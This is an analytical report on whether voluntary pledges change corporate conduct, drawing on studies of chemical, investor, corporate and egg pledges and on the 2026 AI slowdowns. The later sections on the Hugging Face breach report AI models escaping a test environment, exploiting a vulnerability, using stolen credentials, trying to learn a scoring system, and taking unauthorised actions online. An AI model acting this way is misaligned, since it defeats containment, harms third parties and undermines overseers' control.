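The promises that companies kept were also the ones that required little sacrifice. A framework takes a few people some months to write, whereas a company that pauses might lose its lead. Nearly all the promises with dates and public evidence were easy to keep, and no frontier developer has ever publicly promised to stop training on a fixed day, so the record can't show whether such a promise alone would make a company stop.

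There is less evidence about outside checkers, because almost none of these promises included one. Wang's team and the Midas Project examined the companies afterward and without their help. They could embarrass a company but could not ask for its records. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit will be a better test of outside checking, if they get the access they need.

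Law may make the largest difference. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and, according to METR, requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Publishing and following a framework were both voluntary under the Seoul commitments. California can now fine a large developer that ignores its own published framework.

However, a company subject to that law still writes its own framework. If it has to follow whatever it writes, it has a reason to commit to less. Anthropic removed its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect, though it is not known to have acted for that reason. Legislators could set some of the framework's content themselves, such as the thresholds at which a company must stop.

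The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to have an external auditor. A simpler option for campaigners, which doesn't require waiting for a legislature, is to ask each company who its auditor is, which records the auditor may see, and when the first report will be public. If a company refused to give a date, that would help outsiders judge how seriously it took its signature.

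## What have signed pledges changed in other industries?

Most of the pledges that researchers have studied closely in other industries had little or no measurable effect. The clearest exception is an investors' pledge, which had a small effect outside the United States and none inside it. These studies are more informative than those on AI because most compare signers with similar companies that didn't sign.

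### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

According to Nash, who compared codes of conduct across American industries, trade associations tend to write them when the public thinks their industry is unsafe or can't be trusted. The chemical industry had both problems in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the decade the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

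In October 1989 the main US trade association for chemical makers adopted a compulsory programme called Responsible Care. Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices but set their own targets. They promised "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so by 2000, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

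King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could compare the two groups because American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their emissions to the government, whether or not their owners have signed anything. The study covers 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

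The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more for their size. A firm with a poor record has more to gain from joining, since after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it was careful. The selection effect in AI is probably the reverse, since the companies that signed the White House commitments first seem to have been the best prepared.

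After joining Responsible Care, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of the typical variation in firms' yearly improvement. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is good evidence that the program did not speed up its members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it.

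The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at members could easily have called the programme a success. But after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to the firms outside the programme.

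The study's main weakness is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. It also doesn't cover other things the code was meant to improve, such as worker safety.

### Adding outside inspectors

King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this probably needs informed outsiders to impose penalties. The industry was already moving towards outside checks. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a vice-president of Responsible Care said the association had replaced its old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside body.

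This change allowed a second test. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began. They also used a statistical method meant to correct for firms choosing whether to join. On average, they found no discernible effect on emissions.

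An early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that certification reduced members' emissions, which differs from their published result. The published result is the better guide, but the change suggests that the answer depends on how researchers handle the data. Some plants could also have improved even if the average effect was near zero.

Certification did not clearly prevent accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, though, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

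Certification may have had so little effect because an auditor can confirm that a company runs the management system it promised without checking whether its targets are ambitious.

King is more positive about the programme's later history. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The studies of emissions and accidents give little support to the claim that it did. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that outsiders audit nearly 1,200 of their facilities. But these figures don't show what non-members did, which is also the problem with the industry-wide fall in the 1990s.

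### The Business Roundtable's statement

The pledge most like the short statements that AI executives have signed came from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In August 2019, 181 of them signed a statement promising to "deliver value" to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, but they set no target or deadline. Luca Enriques, a law professor at Oxford, called the promise "too generic to actually benefit stakeholders" (Fortune, 2021).

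*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) looked for signs of the promise in more than 600 corporate documents from the 128 US public companies that had signed. Over the next two years, 105 of these companies updated their governance guidelines, which describe whose interests the board should serve. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and still referred only to the interests of shareholders.

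Shareholders also submitted proposals asking 26 of the signers what they were doing to carry out the statement. All 26 opposed the proposals, and most said that signing had not required any changes. In an earlier survey, Bebchuk and Tallarita found that chief executives generally signed without asking for the board approval they would normally seek for a major decision.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not see the statement as a commitment to change how they were governed. It is weaker evidence about how they treated people, since a company can raise wages or reduce pollution without rewriting its guidelines.

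*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 signers with 3,961 other public companies, weighted to resemble the signers in size, profitability, growth and several other respects. The main outcome was whether a company had broken federal rules in the year before the statement (2018) and the year after it (2020), according to a database of official penalties above $5,000.

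Signers were 21 percentage points more likely than their peers to have any violation. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones. Signers did not improve relative to their peers after signing, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal found the same result when they used the two years before and after signing.

The gap between signers and their peers may come partly from how it was measured, because a company with many workplaces has more chances to be fined and the weighting may not fully account for this. The lack of improvement is harder to explain this way, because that finding is based on how each group changed over time. But the pandemic disrupted business in 2020, and two years may be too short for a large company to change.

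Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that signers were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signers also had better environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores when they signed and later.

The two studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signers had better ESG scores, but they argue that these scores mostly reflect how much a company discloses, not how it behaves. A record of fines seems a better test of whether a company keeps its promises to workers. The finding about Russia does concern behavior, but it covers only one unusual decision, which many companies were under public pressure to make. If the signers already had better scores when they signed, signing may have shown what they were already like without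 changing them.

### Investors who promised to invest responsibly

The best evidence of a positive effect comes from the Principles for Responsible Investment, a pledge launched in 2006 with United Nations support. By the end of 2021, it had almost 4,000 signatories, which together managed more than $120 trillion. Signatories promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest, and they must pay an annual fee and report publicly on what they have done.

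Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, studied 684 signatories using data from 2003 to 2017. They scored each investor's portfolio by averaging three rating companies' ESG ratings of the shares it held. They then matched each signatory with a similar investor that had not signed, and compared the two from three years before signing to three years after.

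Outside the United States, signatories improved their scores by about 14% of a standard deviation relative to the matched investors. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an investor from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. The change is small, but real if the matching worked. American signatories did not improve.

American signatories that reported no use of ESG issues in choosing shares had ESG scores 26% of a standard deviation below those of American non-signatories. American investors still attracted more client money after signing, but signatories elsewhere did not.

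This complicates the idea that companies keep promises when their customers care. American clients seem to have rewarded investors just for signing, so investors could benefit without changing their portfolios. Clients can be more demanding when they have better information. Ceccarelli, Glossner and Homanen (2022) found that clients moved more money to signatories whose annual reports got higher scores from the organisation that runs the pledge, especially when independent ratings confirmed those scores.

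Legal uncertainty also seems to have mattered. American investors were unsure whether their legal duty to clients allowed them to consider ESG issues. In 2013, the UK's Law Commission settled a similar doubt by explaining that British investors could consider them, and British signatories then improved relative to British non-signatories. This is only one legal change in one country, but it suggests that some signers hold back because they don't know what the law permits. AI companies that want to coordinate a slowdown face similar uncertainty about competition law.

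The study's main weakness is its outcome measure. An investor can raise its score by selling shares in a polluting company, which may pollute as much as before. The scores also come from the kind of rating that Raghunandan and Rajgopal distrust.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have run the campaigns most like outreach to AI executives. From about 2015, groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals pressed individual restaurant chains, food manufacturers and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date, often 2025. McDonald's promised in 2015 to stop within ten years in the United States and Canada, and in 2024 it said it had done so in the United States.

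These pledges are much easier to check than the Business Roundtable's statement, because a company's eggs either come from caged hens or they don't. The groups also publish lists of which companies have kept their word and campaign again against those that fall behind, so a company can't expect to keep protesters away just by signing.

A count of kept cage-free pledges would exaggerate what the pledges achieved. California and Massachusetts have banned the sale of most eggs from caged hens, so a national chain would have had to change some of its suppliers anyway. A fairer test would compare companies that pledged with similar companies that did not, in states without a ban.

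### Which features make a difference

King writes in the Tuck article that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and evaluate compliance impartially, often using third parties. The American nuclear industry is his and Lenox's main example of success. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

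A powerful regulator backed the institute. Twice, the institute showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees's work is a detailed history, not a comparison with companies outside the institute, so it can't separate the institute's effect from the regulator's.

| Pledge | What signers promised | Who checked | What a laggard risked | Result |
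|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Management practices, with targets they set themselves | The companies | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | No faster improvement than non-members |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | A certified management system | Outside certifiers | Failing certification | No clear average effect |
| Business Roundtable statement | Value for all stakeholders | Nobody | Criticism | No fall in violations relative to peers |
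| Principles for Responsible Investment | To consider ESG issues and report yearly | The pledge's organisers, from signers' reports | Losing clients; removal from the list since 2020 | Small gain outside the US, none inside |
| Nuclear power institute | To meet shared safety standards | Industry inspectors | Action by the federal regulator | Much safer, according to Rees |
| Cage-free eggs | No eggs from caged hens, usually by a date | Advocacy groups | A renewed campaign | Some pledges kept, but laws also changed |

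None of these studies isolates the effect of a single feature, so the table can't prove which feature matters most. It does suggest that outside checking achieves little by itself. Responsible Care had certifiers after 2005 but still no common target for emissions, while the nuclear inspectors worked with a regulator that could act on what they found.

Penalties from the organisers don't explain why investors outside the United States improved, because the organisers only began removing signatories for falling short in 2020, three years after the data end. These investors may have joined because they already meant to change, and used the pledge to announce it.

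A penalty matters most when one company's carelessness hurts the others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company is therefore tempted to save money and rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation. AI companies face the same temptation, since a serious accident at one would probably bring stricter rules for all.

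Customers can penalise companies when regulators don't. Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that customers are the best remaining option until pledges become enforceable, and cited the boycotts of Nike over child labour. But the people boycotting Nike had learned what was happening in its factories, whereas a customer who uses an AI model to write emails can't tell how carefully its developer tested the next model.

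### Where the comparison with AI is weak

There are too few frontier AI developers for a study like King and Lenox's. A researcher can't find a close match for OpenAI among companies that signed nothing, and one unusual company would skew any average. But a promise may be easier to enforce when few companies make it. King and Lenox think that having few companies to watch helped the nuclear institute.

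The nuclear companies also competed much less because regulation protected them from one another, so a plant that shut down for repairs did not lose its customers to a less careful rival. A restaurant that keeps an egg pledge pays more for eggs, but an AI company that paused could fall behind its competitors.

Timing may be the biggest difference between chemical plants and AI companies. Chemical plants' annual emissions reports are enough to identify a plant that pollutes steadily, but an AI company could train a dangerous model and start using it internally between two annual audits. Even a check before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased prototype.

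Researchers could measure the effect of Responsible Care only because Congress had required non-members to report their emissions too. Legislators could do the same for AI by requiring every frontier developer, whether or not it has signed a pledge, to report a few comparable facts, such as security incidents and the computing power it uses for safety research.

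## Can a statement change company behaviour without the companies' signatures?

A collective statement can probably influence companies that never sign it, but it is hard to find a decision that one clearly caused. When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026, they mostly attributed this to security incidents or the growing abilities of their models. The clearest link to a statement is an August post in which Anthropic cited the employees' letter and promised to say more about slowing down.

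### How advocates expect it to work

Tegmark considered the 2023 pause letter a success because he thought it had changed public attitudes, although nobody had paused. He still wanted a pause and thought a debate about standards would lead to one. "Agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause," he said, according to The Decoder. He also hopes that stigma will eventually push the government to act.

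The debate had not slowed the companies by that autumn, when Google was preparing to release Gemini and OpenAI was adding image features to GPT-4. It is also hard to attribute the change in public attitudes to the letter, because the letter appeared a week after GPT-4 and less than four months after ChatGPT, and either product could have alarmed people on its own.

Other supporters of statements care most about common knowledge. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, defended the 2025 superintelligence statement on these grounds, as Zvi recounts. Alexander thinks a vague statement can establish that many people care, after which they can work out specific plans.

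Schulman applied the same idea to the industry, writing that he had signed the July 2026 employees' letter because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", according to *Pacing the Frontier*. An OpenAI researcher who wants to slow down can see from the list of signatures that hundreds of people at Anthropic share the worry, and managers at both companies can see this too.

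However, a company that knows its rivals are worried still doesn't know what they will do, as Altman and Brockman complained in OpenAI's November essay. Common knowledge may help companies start talking about a slowdown, but they would need a way to check on each other.

Employees can also put pressure on a company from inside. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would be angry and stop the company from building it. This is one former employee's memory, but it suggests some of his colleagues thought public opposition could stop them.

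This pressure weakens when worried people leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several people who recently left OpenAI, including its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, and Achiam, who had publicly criticised the company's subpoenas. Former employees can speak more freely, but they no longer attend the meetings where the company makes decisions.

Employees don't all want the same thing either. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that some Anthropic staff believe humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputed Axios' reporting on this and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

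### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the 2025 statement. The poll found that 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence delayed, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported unregulated development. According to Hardin, Tegmark concluded from the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

That doesn't follow from the 5%. Someone who opposes unregulated development might want light regulation and still hope that the United States builds superintelligence first. Others may have had no opinion. Hardin's press release doesn't give the question wording or the sample size, and both matter because most people have seldom thought about the subject.

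Pollsters with no stake in the statement have also found that Americans are uneasy about AI. In NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The article links the growing concern to data centre construction and a series of hacks that used AI.

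None of these results shows that a statement changed anyone's mind. People answered the institute's poll before it published the statement, and a voter who fears AI in 2026 may never have heard of the statement. A researcher could measure its effect by showing it to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers. Removing the famous names from some copies would show how much the signatures matter.

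A few legislators have responded directly to the statement. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, signed it and urged policymakers to consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers".

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, cited Anthropic's own account of its security incidents when he pressed the company in the late summer of 2026. Anthropic had told him that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim "while you withhold the logs". The company's disclosures gave him specific events to ask about and records to demand, which a thirty-word statement on superintelligence could not do.

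### Can a statement backfire?

Zvi thinks the March 2023 pause letter did lasting harm. He declined to sign it because he found it deeply flawed, but he was happy at the time that it existed. In October 2025, he wrote that being happy about it "was a mistake."

Zvi thinks the letter weakened the one-sentence warning that came two months later. He also thinks opponents have used the letter ever since "as a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who says advanced AI might be dangerous. They claim that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which Zvi says is usually false.

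The reaction to the 2025 statement gives him some support. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, treated it as a "Stop AI" letter, although its signers wanted to ban only superintelligence. Ball thought the statement was counterproductive and preferred practical, incremental work. He has also warned against negative polarisation, in which people turn against a cause because they dislike its supporters.

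The pause letter didn't stop Altman, Amodei and Hassabis from signing the warning, so any damage must have come later or affected other people. That damage would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the people who kept quiet for fear of being mocked. Tegmark and Zvi could both be right, since a letter can draw attention to a danger and also make everyone who worries about it easier to caricature.

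In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for a slowdown but dismissed the 2023 calls for a pause, which fits both views. He might have felt less need to distance himself from those calls if the letter had a better reputation, but the letter did not stop him from deciding that AI companies should slow down.

Zvi signed the 2025 statement and thinks it is unreasonable to ask people to stay silent because opponents might exploit their words. Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" but accepted that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

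The 2023 letter may have been easy to criticise because it called for an immediate stop at a particular level of capability. Companies soon passed that level without a catastrophe, so opponents could say the signers had been wrong. A statement that names a condition for stopping, or only a danger, does not go out of date so quickly.

### From the Hugging Face breach to Coxon's resignation

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking skills when two of them, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, broke out of the test environment. They found a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems, according to Nolan.

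Hugging Face noticed the attack and contained it days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The attack became public on 16 July, five days after the second Stop the AI Race march, so the group's first two marches weren't responses to it. The employees' letter followed on 28 July. Nolan links the letter to the alarm over the breach, but the letter doesn't mention the breach and gives the automation of AI research as its reason. Twelve days is also a short time to agree on a text and collect more than 1,100 signatures, so the organisers may have started before the attack became public.

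Krueger, who knows many of the people in these debates, doubted there was one cause. He told Nolan that for many signers "it's just a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to". Zvi noticed in August that people became far more alarmed as they learned more about the hack, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

On 30 July, Anthropic said that its own Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. Five days later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. In both cases the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

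In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so he seems to have given up money, which signing a letter does not require. Alberto thinks the resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream.

Amodei published his first essay on slowing down within days of Coxon's resignation. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes the timing, but the resignation probably wasn't the reason for the essay. Anthropic had already said on 31 August that it would soon say more about pacing, and the two reasons Amodei gave were faster progress and the Hugging Face breach. The resignation may still have affected when he published and how many people paid attention.

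The September protest at Anthropic and OpenAI came five days after the essay, so it could not have caused it.

### What the midterm elections changed

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and that voters' opposition to data centres helped shape some important races. Casar said the new House majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quotes Senator Ed Markey as saying technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing".

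It is less clear how many people based their vote on AI. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hendrycks is a safety campaigner who would presumably like AI to have decided the election, which makes his caution more credible.

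A voter might support restricting data centres because of noise or electricity bills rather than fear of superintelligence. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the ballot measures restricting data centres were in Ohio, and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

The election result can't explain Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, because the company had told prospective investors about the delay by 26 October. The prospect of a Democratic victory might have influenced the decision, but Amodei didn't give that as a reason. The result could more easily have influenced what he and Altman proposed on 30 November, when both knew that a Congress more interested in regulation was about to take office.

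AI executives also helped pay for the campaign. Public First, which Amodei helped fund, spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who wanted stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Brockman helped fund a rival group, Leading the Future, which wanted lighter regulation. Its candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many were in safe seats, so we can't infer much from the two groups' results about which message voters preferred.

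Executives' public warnings may have changed opinion too. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' September comments alerted more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the risks of AI. Some of the public pressure on the companies therefore came from their own comments.

### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI gave more than one reason for its August measures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* names the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might reach the highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI also said it was tightening its standards as models became more capable, not only reacting to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

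OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra took no part in the breach, which makes this the best example of a company slowing down because of what a model could do. But the breach had happened less than a month earlier and had probably made OpenAI more nervous about any model that was good at hacking.

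Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that, in the same announcement, Anthropic said some of its leaders and many employees had signed a letter on pacing, and promised to explain how it would contribute.

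| Decision in 2026 | Reason the company gave | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra's release, 7 August | Astra's hacking abilities | Axios |
| OpenAI announces a two-week training pause, 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and more capable models | Help Net Security; Axios |
| Anthropic pauses some training, announced 31 August | Unauthorised actions by its own models | Anthropic; Axios |
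| Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, 12 September | Faster progress and the Hugging Face breach | Amodei |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, late September | A model had evaded safeguards to reach the internet | Lotz |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Safety concerns raised by its researchers | KTVU |
| Anthropic delays its next model, announced 30 November | A higher standard of safety, with no incident | Lotz |

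Anthropic's promise in August is the best evidence that a statement affected a company's plans. But Amodei had signed the letter, so the promise doesn't show that a statement can influence a company whose leader refused to sign. OpenAI is a better test because Altman did not sign, although the company endorsed the letter. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that OpenAI's researchers could influence a release, but they seem to have done so by raising concerns at work, not by signing a public statement.

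### How much credit belongs to advocacy?

The incidents best explain why the companies slowed down when they did. Campaigners had been asking for a pause for more than three years, but OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of the breach. Advocacy alone can't explain why the slowdown came in August 2026 and not a year earlier.

Rising capability is harder to separate from the incidents. A much weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face, and Amodei feared a worse attack because of both the incidents and the rising capability.

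Advocates may deserve more credit than the companies gave them. Admitting that a protest worked invites more protests, so executives have a reason to say instead that a model is too powerful to release, which also advertises the model. Companies also had a legal reason to describe their decisions as entirely their own after subscribers sued in September and cited the employees' letter as evidence of collusion.

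Years of warnings may also have affected how people understood the breach. Alberto notes that it could be evidence of an uncontrollable technology or of "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Without the earlier debate about losing control of AI, more people might have blamed only careless security.

The letter's language spread. Axios reported in September that the companies had settled on the mild word "pacing" but that "neither is stopping". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause and said pacing meant giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

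Comparing companies helps a little in judging the letter's effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most employees on the letter's list and announced the most delays. But both had suffered serious breaches, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the breaches. Many Google employees signed too, and Hassabis supported Amodei's essay, yet there is no record of a similar training pause at Google. This suggests a letter and a sympathetic chief executive may not be enough to bring about a pause, though Google may have had less dangerous models or kept its delays private.

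The incidents were probably the main cause of the August and September pauses, and rising capability was probably the main cause of the Astra delay. Advocacy seems to have had a smaller effect, mainly by giving worried employees and executives a shared way to talk about slowing down. The strongest evidence for its influence is Anthropic's November delay, which followed no incident, but Amodei's concern about faster progress could also explain that decision.

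Internal documents could test this judgement. Dated drafts of the employees' letter would show whether its organisers began before 16 July, and meeting minutes would show whether executives discussed the letter when they decided to pause. The subscribers' lawsuit or Markey's subpoenas might reveal some of these records. Without them, the most informative event would be a long pause at a company whose employees had just signed a statement and whose models had caused no trouble.
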